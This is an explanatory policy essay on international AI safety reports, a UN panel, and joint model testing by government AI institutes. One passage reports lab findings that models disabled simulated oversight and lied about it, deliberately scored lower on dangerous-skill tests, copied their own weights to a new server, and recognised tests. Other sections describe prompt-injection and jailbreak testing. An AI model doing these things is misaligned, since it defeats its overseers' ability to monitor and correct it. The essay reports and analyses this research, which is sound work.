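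Public descriptions have sometimes overstated governments' role in the report. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Bengio's research institute, Mila, described 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries" and three international organisations, but those countries and organisations had nominated only about a third of the experts. An Associated Press story, which Idaho Business Review ran as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, appeared with a note that 30 countries, including the United States and China, "back the report". Those countries had nominated advisers but had not endorsed the findings. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any supporting government.

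The United Kingdom has more influence than other countries over how the project runs. Its AI Security Institute and Mila together provide the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. A government that wanted to dismiss the findings could cite this, whether or not British officials influence them.

The report is not allowed to recommend policies. This rule made the project acceptable to governments with incompatible laws, and it also limits the report to questions that scientists can answer with evidence. For example, they can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but whether a country should license such models also depends on what its people value.

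Even a report that makes no recommendations is not neutral, because its writers choose which remedies to describe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first full edition for treating risk reduction mainly as a technical matter and argued that reliability is not the same as safety. A model can work as its developer intended and still cause harm if a hospital or police force uses it badly. The 2026 edition partly addresses this criticism with sections on institutional problems and how societies can absorb shocks.

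### How the wording changed

The authors have become more confident about what models can do. They are still unsure how much danger follows from it.

| Edition | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | No strong evidence that existing systems pose this risk | Existing systems pose no significant risk; experts disagree about future ones |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Models give some useful instructions and sometimes plan better than experts with internet access | Existing systems lack the capabilities, but some show rudimentary forms of a few |
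| First update, October 2025 | Models could soon help users develop weapons; the evidence is limited and contested | A few studies, mostly in laboratories, show models recognising tests and misleading evaluators |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Models match or beat experts on many relevant tests; the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain | Existing systems still lack the capabilities, but models now regularly recognise tests |

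Tests of knowledge were part of the evidence that influenced the report's assessment of biological weapons risks. In a study of how well people and models troubleshoot virology laboratory procedures, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

The other was uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit from the model, though they were small and soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues then cited a newer study in which models without the usual safeguards gave "substantial assistance" with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic ran that study on its own model. The company had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of its product, but outsiders would still need to repeat the work before governments could rely heavily on it.

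Several developers added extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would help novices. The tests had not shown that the models would do this, so the safeguards are evidence more of caution than of danger.

It is unclear whether someone with good advice could obtain the materials and carry out the work. Researchers cannot test this directly, because a realistic experiment might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of the other relevant data secret, so more time alone may not settle the question.

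The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from experiments in which researchers give a model a goal and a chance to misbehave. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower on tests of dangerous skills after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server.

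Other results in the 2026 edition were more reassuring. Models often lost track of long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concluded that a severe loss of control would occur only if systems had the necessary capabilities and tended to use them against people's intentions, and if people gave those systems enough access to do harm.

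Experts disagree about all three. Bengio and colleagues cite some who consider human extinction plausible and others who believe that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2025 edition recorded a similar disagreement about timing, and some experts thought the worst risks were "decades away", as quoted in Information Age's *Experts warn of AI dangers in major new report*.

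This honestly reports what experts think, but their views range very widely. Two governments could read the same chapter, reach conclusions on opposite sides of the thresholds in the invented race game, and each cite respected scientists in support.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm if it acts too early, but it may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive evidence.

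Early action can backfire, for example in cybersecurity. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to repair them. Broad restrictions on such models could therefore slow defenders while attackers keep using models they have already downloaded.

But the harm each of the two mistakes would do depends on the measure. A government that requires developers to report incidents can repeal the rule if the reports prove useless, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. Measures that are easy to carry out and reverse therefore need less evidence than burdensome ones, and some of them, such as incident reporting, also produce the missing evidence.

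Waiting may not bring better evidence. The law limits experiments on biological weapons, and tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Evidence about loss of control could get worse as models become more capable.

Governments could decide beforehand what to do if particular evidence appears, as in Mengesha's proposal for plans filed in advance. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw drew attention to "if-then" safety commitments of this kind. For example, a government might promise to restrict access to a model if independent testers found that it gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The government would not have to agree beforehand on how likely that finding was, but it would have to define "substantial",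 and somebody would have to run the test.

### The UN's scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN panel serve three-year terms as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. No country has more than two members. The United States and China each have two, although the United States voted against the appointments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

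Besides its yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, the panel can publish shorter briefs on particular topics. Like Bengio's team, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate covers only civilian uses of AI, so it can examine whether a terrorist group might use a model to make a pathogen but not whether an army might.

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report represents a "broad consensus", which means no member has to agree with every point. The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

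The preliminary report covers many more topics than Bengio's 2026 edition, including education, farming, children's rights and languages. The two agree closely on biological weapons. The preliminary report says that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions on which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions.

The panel sounded more worried about loss of control. It wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more independence, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Its executive summary does not repeat the judgment, from five months earlier, that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. New evidence may explain part of the change. The panel also seems to use the term more loosely, to include losing control of one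 agent for a time, which is much less serious than losing control with no clear way to regain it.

The panel went beyond description and made recommendations. It wrote that agents are a change that "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. A government that opposes regulation could cite these statements as evidence that the panel had exceeded its mandate.

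The short schedule also left mistakes in the report. The panel repeated the outdated claim that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The report's summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the body says roughly 60% were new since 1940, and only for the United States. Neither mistake affects the findings on frontier risk, but line-by-line checking would probably have caught both.

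The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other, and two more members of that panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to his team. Governments should therefore give agreement between the reports somewhat less weight than agreement between two independent opinions.

### The comparison with the climate panel

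Mila describes the International AI Safety Report as inspired by the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The report and the IPCC both summarise existing research and avoid telling governments what to do. They differ most in who approves the text.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Each nominates one adviser | The General Assembly appoints all members | Governments nominate authors; an elected bureau of scientists selects them |
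| Final say on the text | Bengio and the writing team | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line, for the summary |
| Frequency | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with shorter briefs | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between |

IPCC scientists write long technical reports and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet for about a week and go through the summary one sentence at a time, revising each until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that conflict with the full report.

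The main benefit of a joint report is that governments find it hard to disown its findings. In 1995, oil-exporting states argued over the wording of the IPCC's conclusion that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate, but then accepted it. Governments went on to approve stronger wording in each later report. The IPCC called it "likely", then "very likely", then "extremely likely" that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal".

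The IPCC also gives its probability terms fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The International AI Safety Report uses no such scale for its main judgments on biological weapons and loss of control, so a reader cannot tell whether "substantial uncertainty" in one edition means more or less uncertainty than in the next. A scale would not supply missing knowledge, but for narrower claims, such as whether a model gives novices more help than the internet does, it would let governments see how much the report's judgment had changed.

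But approval takes time and gives every government some power over the text. In 2014, governments cut material comparing the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries from an IPCC summary, though it stayed in the full report. In a similar summary on AI, governments might cut the sentences that embarrass a country with a frontier developer, which are often the ones other countries most need. The United States could probably have blocked such a summary altogether in 2026.

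Governments that approve a scientific summary may still not act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

For AI, the present arrangement is probably better for the full reports, because speed and candour matter so much. Governments could still approve a separate summary, perhaps a page of definitions and measured results. They would have less reason to argue about how often a model passed a particular test than about whether AI threatens humanity.

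### A yearly report on a technology that changes every few months

The IPCC can work slowly because most of its findings about the climate remain true for years. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 even its newest evidence was a year old. A study cited by the United Nations panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold in a year.

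Some of the reassurance in the February edition was soon out of date. The edition said that agents failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles, but in the Hugging Face breach that summer, OpenAI's agents kept going for five days. People could still stop the agents, so this was not a loss of control as the report defines it, but an official who relied on the February text would have underestimated them.

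Cybersecurity also changed within months. The February report concluded that AI had mostly sped up existing kinds of attack. In April, according to the United Nations panel, a new generation of models found flaws in widely used software that decades of human review had missed, including one that was 27 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

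Short updates help, and both groups now produce them. But an update on one topic doesn't revise the others, so readers may not know which parts of the last full edition still hold. The authors could mark each main finding with the date of its newest evidence and publicly withdraw any that no longer hold. Definitions, explanations and accounts of expert disagreement change more slowly, so a yearly edition suits them.

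### Have the reports changed what governments believe or do?

Officials have used the International AI Safety Report. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the UK Parliament quoted the 2025 edition on AI systems that had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the ability to undermine oversight. The Australian government presents the report on its website. A free summary prepared with help from more than 100 experts is valuable to a country with few AI specialists of its own, even if it changes no law.

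Many officials will read only the summary, which can leave out qualifications. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that an AI system in a US government competition had found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws, which the organisers had planted for the test. The executive summary of the report's 2026 edition makes the result sound considerably more impressive by giving the same 77% as the share of "vulnerabilities present in real software".

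It is much harder to show that the report changed a decision. Mila announced that the first full edition would inform discussions at the Paris summit, yet neither misuse nor loss of control was among the five themes France had chosen. The clearest precautions that the 2026 edition describes are the extra safeguards that companies adopted in 2025. They did so because of their own tests and policies rather than the report.

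Guterres drew a policy conclusion from the UN panel's work. When it appeared, he said "the science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He then proposed the framework he pressed for in Bridgetown. But he had been calling for international action on AI since 2023, so the panel gave him better support for a position he already held.

There is even less evidence that governments agree. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 32, comprising 29 countries and the same three organisations. The 2026 list includes China but no longer includes the United States, which has most of the leading developers. Scientists at American universities still help to write and review the report.

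Whether a government nominates an adviser doesn't prove whether it accepts the findings. The US government may accept the evidence on biological misuse but not nominate anyone because it objects to international bodies. China may nominate an adviser to have a voice in the process while doubting the chapter on loss of control.

Qiao and colleagues, a largely Chinese team, seem closer to Bengio's team on the evidence, and on some precautions, than on which risks should come first. Their report, published in November 2026, describes many of the same dangers, including deception, self-replication and loss of control over autonomous systems. One of its contributors, Malcolm Murray, also led a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But Qiao and colleagues regard crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and judge that the conditions that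 could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood". They still recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release where harm could be irreversible.

The 2025 edition made only a modest claim about consensus. Its experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions" and hoped their work would help the world move towards greater agreement (quoted in Knott's university lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*).

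Governments could easily make their positions clearer by publishing a short response to each new edition of the report, stating which main findings they accept, which they dispute and on what evidence. If the United States accepted the findings on biological weapons but disputed those on loss of control, other governments would know that further testing for loss of control might change its position. If it accepted both and still refused to cooperate, they would know that more scientific evidence was unlikely to persuade it.

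## What happens when governments test AI models together?

The scientific reports summarise tests run by others, but some governments also test models themselves through AI safety institutes. Since 2024, a group of ten institutes has tested several models jointly. The institutes have learned a lot about testing from these exercises, but less about whether any particular model is dangerous.

An institute's staff choose or design a test, get access to a model, run the test and report the results to their government and usually to the developer. They also research better tests. Most institutes cannot make a developer do anything. The UK, for example, set up its institute to monitor risks but refrained from regulating the development of frontier models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The EU's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

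### Who belongs to the Network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. It launched with a mission statement and more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

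The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is nearly the same group that backed the testing plan at Bletchley, except that Germany and Italy have no seat of their own and Kenya has joined.

China is not a member of the Network, although it has a comparable body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In a November 2026 report co-led by the institute's director, Zeng Yi, Qiao and colleagues ask countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". The Network has a similar purpose. India is not a member either, although the Network has tested models in two Indian languages.

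Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards agreeing on what a company's safety framework should contain and which kinds of information to share with each other. Most of the Network's published joint work has instead been about how to test AI models.

### New names in 2025

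In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation that had held innovators back.

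The Network also changed its name in December, after a meeting in San Diego, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), writing for the trade news service MLex, called it the "latest to drop 'safety' from name". In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government said the name changed because the group's priorities had evolved and AI was developing quickly. The announcement is mostly about trust and adoption, and it uses the word "safety" only in the old name. In February 2026 CAISI listed American values, innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among its own aims in the Network.

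The tests changed less than the names. The joint exercises covered cybersecurity both before and after the British and American institutes were renamed, and they never covered bias. But the stated purpose is now narrower. Governments that disagree about regulation can still work together on measurement, just as they can on a scientific report that makes no policy recommendations, and this focus may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The drawback is that outsiders can expect less. A measurement body has arguably done its job once it publishes its results, whereas people would ask an AI safety institute what it planned to do about a dangerous model.

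### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises.

| Published | Led by | Models | Subject | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | First maths scores more than 5 points apart |
| February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber skills | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable |
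| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed, two for each part | Fraud and data leaks by agents in nine languages; cyber skills | Agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks |

The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the first joint test as a pilot in October and November 2024, to practise testing together before they tried anything harder. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. None of these measures a dangerous capability, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for current models.

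The American institute ran the language test alone. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But every question came with examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

#### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, published at the Paris summit in February 2025, tested models' safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages got only part of the set.

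Singapore ran the prompts through both models on its own testing software, Moonshot. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and unlikely to enable harm. Speakers of each language at the institutes then judged the answers too, and their verdict counted whenever they disagreed with the AI judge.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards in most languages were slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. They failed most often against attempts to get round them, when at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language with one model and 14 points below with the other.

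The UK led a second strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and on about 13,000 prompts from a benchmark the French institute had developed for its own use. It repeated each test ten times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand.

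#### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025 when the Network met in Vancouver, tested agents rather than chatbots. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the institutes did.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hostile instructions. Still others were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. Human annotators and two other AI models judged every step the agent took.

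The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and 46% on average. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, and 23% on average. Even the highest of these pass rates was below that of the weakest category in the second exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

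The larger model failed 54% of the tasks, but not all of those failures involved harmful behavior. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, and it could fail because it couldn't use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such failures. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, so a more capable model could score better without being more careful. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task.

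In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges from the InterCode benchmark. With baseline settings, the better model solved 67.5% of the InterCode challenges but only 10.5% of Cybench, while the other solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models. Letting the models write more than about a million tokens (word fragments) per challenge hardly helped.

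#### Who did the work

The members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any of them.

In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so the test covered risks that worry Kenyans. Singapore then ran the tasks on its own platform, and everyone scored them using Singapore's framework. Canada is rich and played a similar role to Kenya's, so money alone doesn't explain this division of work. The reports don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Either way, supplying tasks and translations doesn't show that a government could repeat the test on a new model by itself. Adan and colleagues want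 each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

### Why the same model gets different scores

In the pilot, all three institutes tested the model on GSM8K by showing it eight solved problems and asking it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems, yet the American score was 96.4% and the Singaporean score was 89.9%. The British score was 94.8%.

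The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes:

- Limits on length. If a model reaches its limit while it is still reasoning, it never gets to state an answer.
- The program that picks the final answer out of the text. It can miss a correct answer that comes in an unexpected format.

After the teams aligned their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its failure rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the original set-up had caused more than 60% of the failures first recorded.

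On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while the UK gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. All three scores are valid. The American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. If these had been scores on a test of a dangerous skill, and a government had promised to restrict any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered the restriction. The higher score is probably the better guide to the risk of misuse, since a determined attacker will also put effort into the instructions.

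Faulty test environments can make a model look weaker than it is. In the third exercise, the instructions for one cyber challenge misnamed a file, and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search of the logs found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but the published success rates may be too low.

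The number of attempts can also affect the score. On InterCode, about half the challenges (49% for one model and 57% for the other) had mixed results over ten attempts. An institute that tried each challenge once could therefore report a very different score from one that counted any success in ten attempts.

Translation adds more differences. The Canadian team translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer tested misuse. In the agent tests, translators also had to change parts of the tools' code. If a name changed in the task but not in the tool, the tool could stop working, and the agent might fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

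Graders disagree, and AI graders tend to be too lenient. In one prompt from the second exercise, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be DNA tested. The model explained what the test would need and added warnings. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, and the human annotator rejected it because the details would help the user get the test done. The AI judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In tests of agents, the disagreement was higher, at 15 to 41% depending on the judge and the language, and it was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

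That is larger than many of the differences between languages that the exercises were meant to find. A government that relied on AI graders alone could easily mistake a grader's error for a gap in a model's safeguards, or miss a real one. Human graders are better, but the annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few annotators.

### The UK–US tests before release

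None of the Network's reports describes testing a model before its release. The British and American institutes had already run such tests together in late 2024, first on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. Both companies had signed agreements that August giving the American institute early access to major models.

The institutes tested Claude and o1 on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results jointly. On the American institute's cyber challenges, Claude did about as well as the best earlier model, and o1 did somewhat better. Testers could usually get past Claude's built-in safeguards with methods that were already public, which was also true of other companies' models at the time.

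The institutes had limited time and called their findings preliminary. They did not advise the companies on whether to release the two models, and both went on sale. Still, these tests came closer than any of the Network's exercises to what leaders had promised at Bletchley, because they examined new models from leading developers for at least some of the skills that worry governments most. Each test also needed only two governments and one company.

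### Joint testing in 2026

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise by the Network up to October 2026, but smaller groups have continued joint testing. In June, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work without being attacked. For example, an agent might not understand that a document is confidential or might take an action that nobody asked for. The idea came from the third exercise, where agents had trouble with harmless tasks of this kind. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, the two institutes also wanted more realistic tasks and tools than the earlier exercise had used.

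Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed the Network's first best practice document (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations of language models, in which a program or another AI model does the scoring. It is meant for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

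The United States helped shape this work even though it had missed the third exercise. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and wrote that the "preliminary consensus" reached there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft guidance on the same subject.

Guidance reaches more people than a single exercise, and automated scoring is a sensible place to start because the exercises had shown how unreliable it can be. But guidance can't replace results on current models. The full Network's newest published exercise, from July 2025, predates the models whose agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. The institutes may well do more together than they publish.

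### What a joint test can establish

Joint testing is a good way to find mistakes in the tests themselves. If Singapore had worked alone, it would probably have published the 89.9% figure and had no reason to doubt it. Joint testing also combines skills that no single institute has, such as fluency in ten languages. In the second exercise, the automated scores looked fairly similar across languages until native speakers checked them.

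The institutes concluded that they should agree on prompts and software in advance. They did so for the cyber tests in the second exercise, and it saved them time. But shared methods can also hide errors. In the pilot, the teams found the errors in Singapore's set-up because the other two teams had got different results. If all three had used Singapore's code from the beginning, they would probably all have reported the same wrong score of about 90%. Common methods make scores comparable, but at least one team should still run the test its own way, as France did in the third exercise with a different model and its own instructions for the AI judge.

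A joint test cannot show that a model is safe. The Network warned that the results of the second exercise did not indicate whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. Bad results are usually stronger evidence than good ones, because a model that helps with a crime during a test has shown that it can, while one that doesn't help may have been given a badly worded request, too few attempts or a tool that didn't work. Newer models are also harder to evaluate, partly because they more often notice that they are being tested, as a few agents did in the third exercise.

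A test also cannot make a developer act. The report on the second exercise suggests that developers train and test their models with material written in each language, not only with English benchmarks. Developers can ignore this suggestion unless they have filed the kind of advance plan that Mengesha proposes or a regulator can require a response.

The institutes also depend on developers for access to closed models. The company decides which version the testers see, for how long, and whether they can examine its internal workings or only its answers. An institute that publishes something embarrassing may worry about its access to the next model. The Network avoided most of this problem by testing mainly open models. Companies made more promises of outside testing in 2026, including in the Paris Call, but access doesn't guarantee evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access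 is not evidence* (2026) points out. An institute can have a week with a heavily restricted version and still learn very little.

Secrecy limits what the institutes can do as a group of ten. The exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks and dealt with fraud, privacy and hacking puzzles, so little in the results was too dangerous to share. Results on biological weapons would be much harder to share. The institutes also have reason to keep test questions secret, because the questions lose their value if a developer trains a model on them, even by accident. Some sharing of this kind is possible, since France decided to let the other members use its own cyber benchmark.

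The Network has been more cautious about companies' reputations than it needed to be. It named both models in its report on the second exercise but did not disclose which scored 85.1% and which scored 73.7%, and it named none in its report on the third. Anonymity probably makes it easier to keep everyone participating, but it also means that a hospital in Nairobi choosing a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers cannot tell which model was up to 31 points safer.

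## Why do countries disagree about which AI risks matter most?

Governments disagree partly about things that no test of a model measures. They define words such as "safety" differently, and they disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and who should decide. Two governments that accept the same facts may still prioritize different harms, for instance if one fears a disaster and the other fears missing out on a useful technology. More evidence would help with only some of these disputes.

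### Two roundtables at Bletchley

At the 2023 summit, two roundtables on the same day used the word "existential" for different threats. According to the UK government's record, Josephine Teo's group, which discussed loss of control, could not rule out an existential threat from future models, but was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would largely escape human oversight. Marietje Schaake's group, which discussed AI's effects on society, saw an existential threat to democracy and rights from existing models.

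These claims are compatible, since Teo's group made a cautious claim about whether humanity will survive and Schaake's group made a bold one about the present state of institutions. Schaake's group also used "existential" more loosely, because a country can rebuild a damaged democracy.

The two groups also wanted different things from governments. Teo's group suggested restricting some frontier development. Schaake's group wanted governments to use the tools they already had and to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. It also wanted tests that measure AI's effects on society, and it wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in how AI is used.

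A government could work on both frontier risks and existing harms. In its summary as chair, the UK government recorded participants' view that the two were "not mutually exclusive", and many wanted to pursue both at once. But summits are short and ministries have limited staff, so organisers and officials still have to choose what comes first.

### Disagreement over words

In Chinese, one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection from accidents, hackers or content that the state considers harmful. The British government separated the two ideas in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses both words together and lists privacy, transparency and human oversight among its principles.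 The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi refers to "secure", "trustworthy" and "robust" AI but does not use the word "safety".

The word "frontier" causes similar trouble. At Bletchley, governments applied it to the most capable general-purpose models and some narrow ones. Qiao and colleagues also include agents, groups of agents that work together, and robots and vehicles built on such models. This wider definition changes who is responsible. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a company connects it to a payment system, and under this definition that company is also running frontier AI.

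A shared glossary could resolve most of this disagreement, and the OECD's definition of an AI system shows that governments can agree on definitions. They don't always want to, because vague wording lets each government sign a text and interpret it to fit its own policy.

### Disagreement over facts

The main factual dispute is over how likely humans are to lose control of AI. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that models might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They said this could pose "severe" risks and that they needed more data on highly capable agents. Qiao and colleagues list much the same dangers but consider the triggers poorly understood. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against focusing policy on "speculative risks" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by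 Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

All three positions start from the view that the evidence is incomplete but lead to different conclusions. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds beyond which a risk would be severe. Qiao and colleagues want tests and preset thresholds where harm could be hard to reverse. Kratsios argued that focusing on such risks would hold back competition.

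Part of the apparent dispute about facts is about who bears the burden of proof. At Bletchley, the scientists' roundtable wanted the burden to stay with the companies that sell the models, while Kratsios in effect put it on those who want restrictions. Two people can agree that the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 20% and still disagree about who has to narrow that range before anyone acts.

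### Present harms, catastrophe or being left behind

People who put present harms first argue that these harms have identifiable victims. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring program needs help now, and regulators know how to investigate such a case. A future catastrophe is harder to work on because nobody knows what form it would take. Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits the leading companies, since it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from how people use them today.

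The case for putting catastrophe first is that people usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, and some accidents would leave no survivors to learn from them. Even a small chance of such an event may justify a lot of effort to prevent it. The weakness is that a large enough disaster can seem to justify almost any precaution, however poor the evidence.

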